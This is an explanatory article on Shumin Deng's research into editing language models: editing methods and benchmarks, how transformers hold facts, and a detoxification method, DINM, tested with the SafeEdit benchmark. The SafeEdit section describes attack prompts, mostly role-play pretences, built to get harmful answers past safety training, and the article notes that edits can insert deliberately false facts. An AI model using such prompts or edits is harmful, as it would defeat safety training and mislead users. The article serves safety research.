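# Shumin Deng on knowledge editing, detoxification and unlearning in large language models

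## Who is Shumin Deng, and what does editing a language model mean?

Shumin Deng is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in China. Since 2023 she and her colleagues have published on knowledge editing (or model editing), which means changing a trained language model's behaviour on a chosen fact or kind of request without retraining it or altering its other behaviour. A model's knowledge stops where its training data stop, and some of it is wrong. Editing is useful mostly because retraining a large model to fix a handful of errors takes a great deal of computing. Deng and the same colleagues have also worked on two safety problems, harmful answers and private data that a model has memorised.

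### Career and part in the work

Deng earned her doctorate at Zhejiang University under Huajun Chen. She worked on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and on information extraction, which means pulling such facts from text. From 2018 to 2022 she also worked on a knowledge graph for online retail as a research intern at Alibaba. She was a research fellow at the National University of Singapore from October 2022 to January 2026. In April 2026 she returned to Zhejiang as a ZJU100 Young Professor in the College of Artificial Intelligence, though her homepage still lists the Singapore post. She heads the college's ZJUNLP team, which works on natural language processing, according to the university's form describing the college's research teams, *人工智能学院科研团队情况介绍表*.

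She has done nearly all of her editing research with others. She is one of five equal first authors on *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), which introduced the KnowEdit benchmark. On most of the other papers she is a middle author, such as sixth of eight on *Editing Large Language Models* by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), which compares editing methods. Her ACL Anthology author page, *Shumin Deng*, lists her last, the customary place for a senior author, on several papers from 2025 and 2026. Two of those are about steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it runs. She also taught part of a conference tutorial in November 2023, outlined in *Editing Large Language Models* by Zhang, Yao and Deng (2023). Her forty minutes were on methods that leave a model's own weights unchanged. The same three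 gave another tutorial in 2024.

Deng is not an author of the paper behind EasyEdit, the group's open-source editing software, though several of her regular co-authors built the tool. Her name is not among the fourteen on the original paper (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *EasyEdit*) or on the published version (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *EasyEdit*), and the paper is missing from her Anthology page. The Deng who co-wrote the paper on its successor (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *EasyEdit2*) is Xinle Deng. Readers could easily credit Shumin Deng with EasyEdit because the KnowEdit study, which has her among its first authors, contains the words "we have released" about the software, and the college's form lists it among her team's main results.

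The software they built, EasyEdit, makes editing methods easier to compare. Previously, each method came with its own code and its own test. With EasyEdit, the user supplies a question and the new answer, then picks a method and a model. The software makes the edit through one common function, tests the model before and after, and returns the scores along with the changed model. A setting determines whether each edit starts from the original weights or is added to earlier edits.

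### How a transformer holds a fact

Methods that rewrite a model's weights rest on a picture of where facts sit. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Every layer adds to that list. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the hidden state after layer l is

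h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) comes from the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and m(l) comes from the MLP layer, which processes one token position at a time. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP layer works as a store of keys and values. Its first weight matrix responds to a pattern in the input (the key), and its second returns a vector (the value) that makes certain next words more likely. Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing to look for facts in these stores. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving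 the right answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLP layers, whose contribution at that position peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve the properties of a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

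This is evidence about which states carry a fact while the model runs, but not quite about which weights hold it. Zhang and colleagues cite some researchers' warning that a neuron with a readable pattern does not necessarily "store" knowledge in any ordinary sense.

*Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), is the broadest statement of the group's own view. Deng is the fifth of its thirteen authors. They count a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence, and they sort the literature under five hypotheses. The first is that knowledge is stored in separate regions, such as particular MLP layers or attention heads. They think this ignores too much, and present a second hypothesis alongside it, that the connections between regions represent knowledge. Their example is the capital of Ireland. Early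 on, MLP layers enrich the token "Ireland" with facts about the country. The relation "capital of" then moves to the last token, and finally attention heads in later layers extract "Dublin". A set of parts that is enough to produce a fact in this way is called a knowledge circuit.

The other three hypotheses go further and have less evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that models reuse the same components for related tasks, that they may create new knowledge by extrapolating from known points, and that conflict and integration occur together whenever their knowledge changes. They also call what models learn fragile, because a model may answer a question but fail when it is reworded, or recite a fact but fail to reason from it. They attribute this mainly to the training data, such as facts that appear in too few wordings. They add that editing can itself worsen conflicts between stored facts.

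The survey's most speculative idea is "dark knowledge", which would stay unknown to people, to machines or to both even if machines could train on every kind of data. The examples are patterns in data too large for a person to work through (unknown to people), hunger and loneliness as people know them (unknown to machines), and the origin of the universe (unknown to both). Wang and colleagues label this a hypothesis and report no test of it, and the editing methods don't depend on it. The choice between the first two hypotheses matters more, because if a fact is stored in the connections, a change to one layer may not reach every route by which the model uses it.

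### What counts as an edit

Yao and colleagues gave the definition that later work still cites. An edit starts from a question xₑ and the answer yₑ that the model should give from now on. Write f for the original model and f′ for the edited one. Then

f′(x) = yₑ if x lies in I(xₑ, yₑ)

f′(x) = f(x) if x lies in O(xₑ, yₑ)

I is the set of in-scope inputs, which contains the question itself and its rewordings. O is the set of out-of-scope inputs, which are unrelated to the edit. The edited model should give the new answer for inputs in I and behave exactly as before for inputs in O.

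Their worked example concerns Watts Humphrey. The model's answer to "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" is Trinity College, and the edit changes it to the University of Michigan. Four measures describe how well this went:

- **Reliability** is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact question that was the object of the edit. Here it should answer "University of Michigan".
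- **Generalisation** is how often it does so when the question is reworded, say as "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?"
- **Locality** is how often answers to unrelated questions stay as they were. The capital of Ireland should still be Dublin.
- **Portability** is how often the model draws the right consequences. To "Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies?" it should now answer Ann Arbor and no longer Dublin.

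Yao and colleagues added portability, which fits awkwardly with their own formula. The correct city is neither yₑ, which is a university, nor the old answer, so the formula, read literally, doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues' definition, given a year later, is stricter still, since it requires all knowledge except the edited piece to stay the same. Read literally, it would require the model to keep placing Humphrey in Dublin. Neither team can have meant this, but a method could satisfy the definition of an edit and still leave the model with inconsistent beliefs.

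None of the four measures depends on whether the new answer is true, so an edit that introduces an error scores as well as one that corrects an error. Many of the standard test edits are deliberately false to ensure that the model doesn't already know the answer.

### Four families of methods

The simplest way to edit a model is to leave its weights unchanged and store the new facts outside it. SERAC stores the edits in a memory and trains a classifier to estimate whether a new question falls within the scope of any edit. If so, a second model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. IKE uses only the original model and puts the new fact into the prompt, along with worked examples that show the model when to use a new fact and when to keep its old answer.

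Other methods freeze the existing parameters and add new ones. T-Patcher adds one neuron to the last MLP layer for each mistake and trains it to respond only when that mistake comes up. GRACE keeps a codebook, a growing list of stored hidden states, and swaps one in when an input matches an edit.

Locate-then-edit methods look for the original weights that seem to carry a fact, then calculate a change to them. ROME, from Meng and colleagues, rewrites one fact in one MLP weight matrix. MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that MEMIT spreads the change over a range of layers, each of which closes an equal share of the remaining gap between the hidden state and its target. Within each layer, MEMIT solves a least-squares problem with two groups of terms, one to preserve the old associations and one to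 make the new keys return the new values.

Learned editors also change the weights, but without first searching for where the model stores the fact. MEND trains a small auxiliary network on many example edits. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer would produce a gradient, which is a direction in which to move the weights. MEND's network learns to turn that gradient into a change that does less damage to the model's other answers. It uses a compressed, low-rank form of the gradient to limit the computation required.

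Wang and colleagues used EasyEdit to test several of these methods on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, with a standard set of factual questions. Scores are percentages. The last column gives the time for ten edits on a version of the original LLaMA of about the same size.

| Method | Family | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
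| SERAC | external memory | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 | 8.46 |
| IKE | prompting | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 | 4.57 |
| GRACE | added parameters | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 | 142.68 |
| ROME | locate-then-edit | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 | 187.90 |
| MEMIT | locate-then-edit | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 | 169.28 |
| MEND | learned editor | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 | 6.39 |

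GRACE is the clearest example of why more than one measure is needed, since it is almost perfect on the exact question but useless when the question is reworded. IKE has the opposite problem, because the extra text in the prompt also changes unrelated answers. The fast times for SERAC and MEND exclude the training that both need beforehand.

The portability scores may not be a reliable measure of an edit's effect. GRACE scores 56.87 even though its edits hardly ever work when the prompt is reworded. An unedited model might well score about the same, in which case very little of ROME's 57.47 would come from the edit.

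### ROME's update, worked by hand

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory: multiply it by a key and it returns a value. To edit the Humphrey fact, the method first needs a key k\* that stands for the subject. It runs the model on his name after 50 short random openings and averages the activity inside the MLP layer at the last token of the name. Next it needs a value v\*. It searches for a vector that, in place of the layer's normal output at that token, makes the model answer "University of Michigan". A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "Watts Humphrey is a", since the edit should leave the rest of the man alone. The new matrix is then

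Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value the layer currently returns. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all matrices that return v\* exactly for k\*, the edited matrix changes the stored associations least in the least-squares sense.

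As a two-by-two example of the formula, let W and C both be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that W returns every key unchanged. If k\* = (1, 0) and the new value is v\* = (1, 2), the gap is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2) and the denominator is 1. The update is then the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and adding it to W gives Ŵ, with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
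|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to it | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 2.2) |

The edited key returns the new value, and the orthogonal key still returns its old one. The similar key picks up 0.8 of the change, in proportion to its overlap with the edited key. This spillover is desirable generalisation if the similar key belongs to another mention of Watts Humphrey, but a failure of locality if it belongs to some other engineer.

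C limits the damage. Suppose the keys in use are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The same edit now gives a Ŵ with the rows (1, 0) and (2, −1). The key (1, 1) still returns (1, 1), although it overlaps heavily with the edited key. The unused key (0, 1) now returns (0, −1), because the formula has moved the disturbance into a direction where nothing was stored. With two keys in two dimensions, the protection is perfect. A real layer serves far more keys than it has dimensions, so ROME can only keep the total disturbance small, and some facts will shift.

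### Detoxification and unlearning

Detoxification means changing a model so that it gives safe responses to harmful requests. Unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain training data. Deng and her colleagues have worked on both. Zhang and colleagues count erasure as one of the three basic tasks of knowledge editing, along with insertion and modification.

Detoxification and unlearning are harder to specify than the Humphrey edit. A corrected fact has one right answer and a fairly small scope, so a tester can write out the question, a few rewordings and some consequences. A harmful request has many acceptable replies, and its scope includes every disguise an attacker might think of. Unlearning supplies no new answer, so the tester has to check whether the old one is gone, and a model that leaves out a home address in its response to one prompt may still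 include it in its response to another.

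## How well does changing a single fact work, and why do changes fail to spread?

The best editing methods change a model's answer to a single question almost every time, but they do much worse on questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Yao and colleagues measured this gap in their 2023 comparison, mostly on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Many of their edits came from ZsRE, a standard set of factual questions and their rewordings.

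### From one answer to its consequences

Yao and colleagues tested portability in three ways. An alias question uses another name for the subject, such as "ping pang" for table tennis. A reversed question reverses the relation, so if an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model should name Nebaioth as Babur's son. A one-hop question, like the one about the city where Watts Humphrey lived as a student, also depends on a second fact. GPT-4 wrote the one-hop questions, and the researchers kept only those where the model already knew the second fact, so that they could attribute a wrong answer to the edit. This filter was fairly loose, since the right answer only had to be among the model's ten most likely.

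The scores below are percentages for GPT-J on ZsRE.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Alias | Reversed | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 |
| T-Patcher | 97.12 | 94.95 | 96.24 | 96.65 | 33.62 | 3.10 |
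| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |

ROME is nearly perfect on the first three measures but gets only half of the one-hop questions right, and its alias score is even lower. The rewordings used to measure generalisation mostly keep the subject's name, and ROME stores its change under a key computed from that name, so a different name may not retrieve it. SERAC falls from about 90 to 5.53, partly because its second model had only 162 million parameters here. IKE spreads a change best, probably because the model can reason from a fact in its prompt, but its locality is poor here too.

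Zhang and colleagues' 2024 KnowEdit benchmark gives a different ranking. On its version of ZsRE, with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, SERAC scores 56.48 for portability and ROME scores 52.63. The model and the mix of questions are different, so portability scores are comparable only within one study.

KnowEdit covers more kinds of edit than the 2023 comparison, with one dataset for inserting knowledge, four for modifying it and one for erasing it. Its "edit success" measure combines reliability and generalisation. The table compares ROME with FT-M, which fine-tunes one MLP layer on the new answer.

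| Dataset | Edit | Test items | ROME success | ROME locality | FT-M success | FT-M locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | insert facts added after July 2022 | 1,266 | 97.18 | 54.77 | 100.00 | 64.33 |
| ZsRE | modify answers to factual questions | 1,230 | 96.77 | 53.67 | 99.98 | 89.78 |
| WikiBio | correct false sentences in biographies by GPT-3 | 1,392 | 96.08 | 62.74 | 100.00 | 93.38 |
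| WikiData counterfact | insert false facts about well-known subjects | 885 | 98.57 | 51.97 | 100.00 | 76.76 |
| ConvSent | change the sentiment towards a topic | 800 | 45.79 | – | 46.10 | – |
| Sanitation | replace private details with "I don't know" | 80 | 85.00 | 50.31 | 75.00 | 47.07 |

(ConvSent measures locality on a different scale.) Zhang and colleagues judge FT-M the best method overall, though it is simpler than some of the others. No method did well on sentiment, where the highest score was SERAC's 62.75. On erasure, ROME blocked most of the private details but changed about half of the answers it should have kept, while SERAC and MEND erased nothing.

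### Damage to other answers

ROME's locality was 99.19 in the 2023 comparison but about 54 on ZsRE in KnowEdit. The model was different, and the unrelated questions used to measure locality were harder. In 2023 they came from a general set of search questions, whereas KnowEdit also includes questions about other properties of the same subject. Yao and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in ROME, which scored 50.35 on GPT-J when they placed the edited statement before an unrelated question.

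The group's ConceptEdit study (2024) edited the definitions of concepts instead of single facts. It found that editing a concept's definition can distort what the model knows about instances of that concept.

ROME also performed poorly on OPT-13B, with a reliability of 22.23 and a generalisation of 6.08, although it worked well on the larger GPT-NeoX-20B. Its update formula requires the inverse of C, the matrix built from the keys already in use, and for OPT-13B that matrix has no inverse. This happens when the sampled keys leave some direction unused. In two dimensions, for example, if every key were a multiple of (1, 0), C would have a row of zeros and therefore no inverse. Yao and colleagues tried a least-squares approximation, but it didn't help much.

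### Tests closer to ordinary use

High scores for single edits depend partly on how the tester reads the model's output. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Average reliability was about 96% on the usual editing test. When they scored the answers the way other researchers score question answering, the chat version of Llama-2 got 38.5% right.

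They trace the drop to four features of the usual test, which they attribute to earlier work including the 2023 comparison:

- The tester asks the exact question from the edit, without any surrounding instructions.
- The tester supplies the correct answer word by word as the model generates (known as teacher forcing), so an early mistake cannot cause later ones.
- The tester cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer.
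- An answer that partly matches the correct one gets partial credit.

Yang and colleagues changed these features one at a time on Llama-3-8B. For ROME, adding instructions lowered reliability from 98.5% to 93.0%. Without instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered it from 98.5% to 96.7%, and marking answers right or wrong instead of giving partial credit lowered it to 95.4%. Letting the model decide when to stop then lowered it to 47.8%, a far larger drop than the one from removing teacher forcing, which they single out in their abstract.

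Some of these failures therefore occur because the model keeps generating text after giving the right answer. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first physics laureate and went on repeating his name. Another correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". The 38.5% understates how often an edited model produces the right answer, but it is probably closer than the usual test's score to what a user would experience. This stricter test also separates methods that score similarly on the usual one. On QAEdit with Llama-2, ROME falls from 95.5% to 58.5%, while GRACE falls from 98.3% to 1.2%.

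### Many edits in a row

Maintaining a model by editing would require many corrections. In the 2023 comparison, ROME still worked well after 10 successive edits but had degraded by the 100th. MEND was already much worse after 10. SERAC and T-Patcher, which do not change the original weights, stayed fairly stable.

Zhang and colleagues found little damage to general abilities after five edits. Under ROME, Llama-2's score on the TriviaQA quiz questions went from 45.39 to 45.19. Their check on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, is close to useless because the unedited model scored 6.87, when guessing should yield about 25. The model had presumably failed to answer in the expected form. After 1,000 edits, scores had fallen sharply on every measure under all three methods they tested, including ROME.

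Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the decline more closely in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, using the base version of Llama-2 and a working MMLU test. The unedited model scored 0.459. With ROME, it scored 0.442 after 20 edits, 0.270 after 50 (barely better than guessing) and 0.001 after 100. With MEMIT, it still scored 0.443 after 100 edits but fell to zero by 500. After 10,000 edits the models returned empty strings or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the "muting effect".

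They also report that a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, but the evidence is thin. On the chat version of Llama-2, 20 ROME edits lowered accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, from 0.518 to 0.487. Each question has two possible answers, so the model was barely better than chance before the edits.

Results for MEND conflict. In Li and colleagues' tests, the edited model's MMLU score stayed at 0.457 through 1,000 edits, whereas Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits the model got none of the edited questions right and preserved none of its unrelated answers. Li and colleagues measured general ability and did not check whether the edits had lasted. Their flat scores might mean that the edits had little effect, though differences in data or settings could also explain them.

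Yang and colleagues' own test of 1,000 edits gave the worst results. They say that every method except FT-M was nearly unusable, with an average reliability of 9.3%, but their table shows that this average includes FT-M. Without it, the average is just under 3%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but on Llama-3-8B it preserved only 0.4% of unrelated answers. GRACE preserved all of them but learned almost nothing.

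The newer AlphaEdit was designed to avoid this kind of damage. It restricts each change to directions that the protected knowledge does not use. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) edited every ZsRE fact into each model, one by one, and then let the model generate its answers freely. With Llama-3.1-8B, ROME and MEND scored zero on every measure. AlphaEdit scored 69.49 for reliability but only 8.56 for portability. He and colleagues measured locality by counting correct answers, so even the unedited model scored only 14.26, compared with 8.38 for AlphaEdit.

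They also tested a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged. It stores the new facts as text, looks up the relevant one and adds it to the prompt. It scored 84.40 for reliability and 46.41 for portability. This is a strong argument against weight editing for ordinary factual updates, at least where the operator can run a lookup with every question.

Models that reason before answering can abandon an edited fact as they reason. In a study by He and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model edited to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles began with Dagobert, wrote "Wait, no" and ended up with Clovis I. Making 100 edits with ROME also cut the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 53.47 to zero, whereas with AlphaEdit it was still 53.12.

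### Why some long sequences stay stable

Recent work suggests that collapse is avoidable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that survive sequences of 20,000 edits, made in 200 batches. They found that these editors share a step which they call lifelong normalisation. For each edit, the editor takes the hidden state entering the layer and the gradient at its output, and joins them into one vector z. It then rescales z:

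z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. The editor computes its weight change from the rescaled vectors, with a penalty on large changes. Each new batch also updates the mean:

m(new) = m(old) + (n/N) × (batch mean − m(old))

where n is the size of the batch and N the total number of edits so far. With batches of 100, the second batch moves the mean halfway towards its own average, but the twentieth moves it by only a twentieth of the gap.

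Performance collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed this step. With it in place, edits in the second half of a sequence worked better if the first half had come before them. They attribute this to early edits giving the editor a good estimate of a typical gradient. They prove that the weight changes then become nearly orthogonal, so they interfere less, and that their size stays bounded. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients drifts less and less as editing continues. They cannot observe that distribution directly, but their running estimates behave as the assumption requires. Their own method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up round of edits and a fuller form of the rescaling.

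This is a good answer to the objection that long sequences of edits destroy a model. But Ma and colleagues set only three goals for an editor: the model should recall the new fact, recall it when the question is reworded, and keep its unrelated knowledge. Stable performance on these goals would not show that the model can reason from what it has learned.

### The route a fact takes through the model

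Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked inside the model to see why edits fail to spread. Deng is the sixth of the seven authors. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. Nearly every node has a connection to every later one, because each adds to the running sum that later nodes read. To find the circuit for a fact, they go through the connections one by one:

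1. Give the model a prompt such as "The official language of France is" and record the log probability of the right answer.
2. Set the contribution of one connection to zero and run the model again.
3. Calculate how far the log probability has dropped.
4. Keep the connection if the drop reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise remove it and go on to the next.

In symbols, the score of a connection e is

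S(e) = log G(o | s, r) − log G/e(o | s, r)

where G is the current graph, G/e is the same graph without e, and o is the right answer for subject s and relation r. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.50 and the threshold is 0.01. A connection whose removal lowers the probability to 0.40 scores 0.22 and stays. One whose removal lowers it only to 0.499 scores 0.002 and goes. A connection that had been pushing the answer down gets a negative score and goes too, so a circuit can outperform the whole model.

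Yao and colleagues built a circuit for each of 14 relations in GPT-2 Medium and ran it alone. They measured how often the correct answer was among the ten most likely next tokens. The circuits used less than 10% of the model's computation graph and averaged 0.73 on the validation facts used to build them, compared with 0.98 for the whole model. The whole model scored so high because the researchers chose facts it already knew. On test facts, the circuits averaged 0.47 and the whole model 0.44, while random circuits of the same size scored zero.

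The averages hide very large differences between relations:

| Relation | Validation: whole model | Validation: circuit | Test: whole model | Test: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark and country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country and capital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Occupation and gender | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

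For fruit colours, the circuit loses most of the full model's performance, so it can hardly be the whole mechanism. Yao and colleagues suggest that the score for languages rises from 0.16 to 0.75 because the rest of the model had been adding noise. But a circuit that merely favours the names of languages could also often place the right one in its top ten, even if it held little information about the country.

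### What an edit does to that route

Some attention heads in the circuits have recognisable functions. A "mover head" carries information from the subject to the end of the prompt. A "relation head" attends to words such as "language" and promotes tokens that fit them.

Yao and colleagues then edited a fact about a controller to make the model answer "Intel". Before the edit, one mover head in layer 15 copied the word "controller". After a ROME edit, the same head extracted "Intel" from the subject's position. Fine-tuning the first layer with FT-M instead wrote "Intel" into that layer's output so strongly that it dominated the later layers. Both edited models also answered "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server. Yao and colleagues conclude that such edits may add a signal to the circuit without changing the stored fact.

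This could explain the poor one-hop scores. In another case, the researchers changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China and asked for the capital of his home country. The edited model answered "China", and a mover head that had previously extracted the capital now extracted the new country. The unedited model still gave the right answer when the researchers removed the words about the home country, which showed that it had been taking a shortcut. An editor cannot update an intermediate reasoning step that the model never used.

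Hallucinations can arise in the same way. For "The official currency of Malaysia is called", both the correct answer, "Ringgit", and the wrong one, "Malaysian", build up in the earlier layers, and then a mover head picks "Malaysian". Worked examples in the prompt bring new attention heads into the circuit, and removing those heads lowers performance much more than removing random ones. On comparative adjectives, the score fell from 62.24 to 32.55 without the new heads and to 58.18 without random heads. This fits with IKE's success at spreading a change, although Yao and colleagues did not test IKE. The Intel, Mugler and Malaysia examples are case studies of small models.

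The group's later method, CaKE (2025), applies this diagnosis by training the model on a few examples that require using the new fact as a step in longer reasoning, so that the change reaches the circuits that do the reasoning. The reported average gain is 20% on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions about edited facts. This result supports the diagnosis, but the method makes editing more like ordinary training, since someone has to supply examples of how to use each fact.

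### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit had little to do with where causal tracing located the fact. They were testing the assumption behind locate-then-edit methods, that a fact should be changed where the model stores it. Zhang and colleagues cite this result and add their own evidence from tracing three statements about the Japanese group SMAP. Two of the statements were connected (the group comes from Japan, where the language is Japanese) and the third was about something else, but all three traces pointed to roughly the same layers. Tracing seems to find where the model processes the name rather than where it stores a particular fact.

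The Intel case supports the same conclusion, since fine-tuning the first layer produced the new answer even though the model normally assembles such answers in much later layers. A strong enough signal from one part of the model can override a fact held in another. The choice of layer still matters, and Yao and colleagues note that the same method's results vary a lot between layers. But an editor can find a good layer by trial and error, without a theory of how the model stores facts. Locating facts has so far been more useful for explaining why edits fail, as with Mugler's home country, than for choosing which weights to change.

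## Can editing stop a model from giving harmful answers?

Editing can make a small language model refuse most harmful requests, including ones unlike the example used for the edit. In the first tests, though, adding an instruction to the prompt could produce about half of the improvement by itself. The edited models also tended to repeat themselves and to refuse harmless requests.

ROME and MEMIT don't suit this task, because they compute their update from the name of a subject. A harmful request may be several sentences long and have no clear subject, and the harm in a response lies in its overall meaning. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a benchmark, SafeEdit, and an editing method, DINM. Deng is the fifth of the paper's ten authors.

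### The SafeEdit benchmark

SafeEdit covers nine categories of unsafe content: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, unethical conduct, privacy, pornography and politics. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each category, or 540 in all. The researchers also collected 48 attack prompts, texts placed around a question to get past a model's safety training. Most set up a pretence, such as a role for the model to play.

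Each entry combines a question and an attack prompt with a safe response, written by GPT-4, and an unsafe one from an older OpenAI model. The test set has 1,350 entries, made from 90 questions and 15 attack prompts. For each entry, the researchers edit a fresh copy of the model and then give it five kinds of request:

- the same question with the same attack prompt
- the same question with no attack prompt
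- the same question with a different attack prompt
- a different question with the same attack prompt
- a different question with a different attack prompt

The researchers trained a classifier on hand-labelled responses to judge whether each reply is safe, and it is about 97% accurate. They call the average over the last four kinds of request "defence generalisation". They also measure fluency, question answering and summarisation.

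### How DINM edits a model

DINM stands for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, named after the monitoring of a patient's nervous system during surgery. It needs a single example, made up of an attack, a safe response and an unsafe one.

DINM first picks a layer. It runs the model on both responses and compares the hidden states after each layer l:

d(l) = ‖h_safe(l) − h_unsafe(l)‖

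The layer with the largest distance d is the "toxic layer", and DINM edits only the second matrix of the MLP there. Ten training steps then reduce the loss

L = 0.1 × Lₑ + L_c

Lₑ = −log P′(safe response | X, S)

L_c = KL( P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S) )

P is the original model, P′ is the edited model and q is an ordinary request. S is a short instruction that DINM adds to the end of every request, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable. Lₑ falls as the safe response becomes more probable. L_c is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it limits how much the edit changes the model's answers to ordinary requests.

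Suppose each answer is a single word. Raising the probability of the safe answer from 0.01 to 0.5 lowers Lₑ from 4.61 to 0.69, which reduces the total loss by 0.39. If the same change lowers the probability of the usual answer to an ordinary question from 0.9 to 0.8, and one other word gains the difference, L_c rises by only 0.04, so the total loss still falls. If that probability dropped to 0.5 instead, L_c would rise by 0.51 and the total loss would increase.

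### Results against other methods

DINM raised defence generalisation from 43.51% to 86.74% on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA2, and from 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral-7B. MEND, the learned editor, reached 62.47% on LLaMA2 and 66.12% on Mistral. An edit made with an example from one category also worked on the other eight.

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with two standard ways of making a model safer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better response in each of many pairs. Both methods used the full training set, whereas DINM used one example in each of three runs. In the table below, "defence" is the average for bare questions and for new questions with new attacks, on a separate test set. "QA" is the score on TriviaQA.

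| Method | LLaMA2 defence | LLaMA2 QA | Mistral defence | Mistral QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.93 | 55.15 | 47.96 | 51.24 |
| SFT | 81.30 | 54.63 | 87.53 | 10.25 |
| DPO | 84.20 | 50.14 | 93.70 | 6.12 |
| DINM | 92.20 | 51.62 | 97.12 | 42.88 |

DINM's lead on LLaMA2 is probably smaller than it looks. The paper's appendix lists scores of 84.32, 87.53 and 92.84 for the three runs, which average 88.23 rather than 92.20. The weakest run only just matches DPO. On Mistral, SFT and DPO nearly destroyed the model's ability to answer questions. Damage that severe suggests the training went badly, so these may be weak versions of both methods.

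### How much of the gain comes from the edit?

The unedited models in the main results did not receive instruction S, but Wang and colleagues also tested the instruction and the edit separately, so their effects can be compared. "All four" means defence generalisation, and "new" covers only new questions with new attacks.

| Setup | LLaMA2, all four | LLaMA2, new | Mistral, all four | Mistral, new |
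|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.51 | 21.15 | 47.30 | 48.70 |
| Instruction only | 65.26 | 55.33 | 74.33 | 74.81 |
| Edit only | 77.72 | 52.17 | 75.65 | 60.60 |
| Both | 86.74 | 77.54 | 96.84 | 93.59 |

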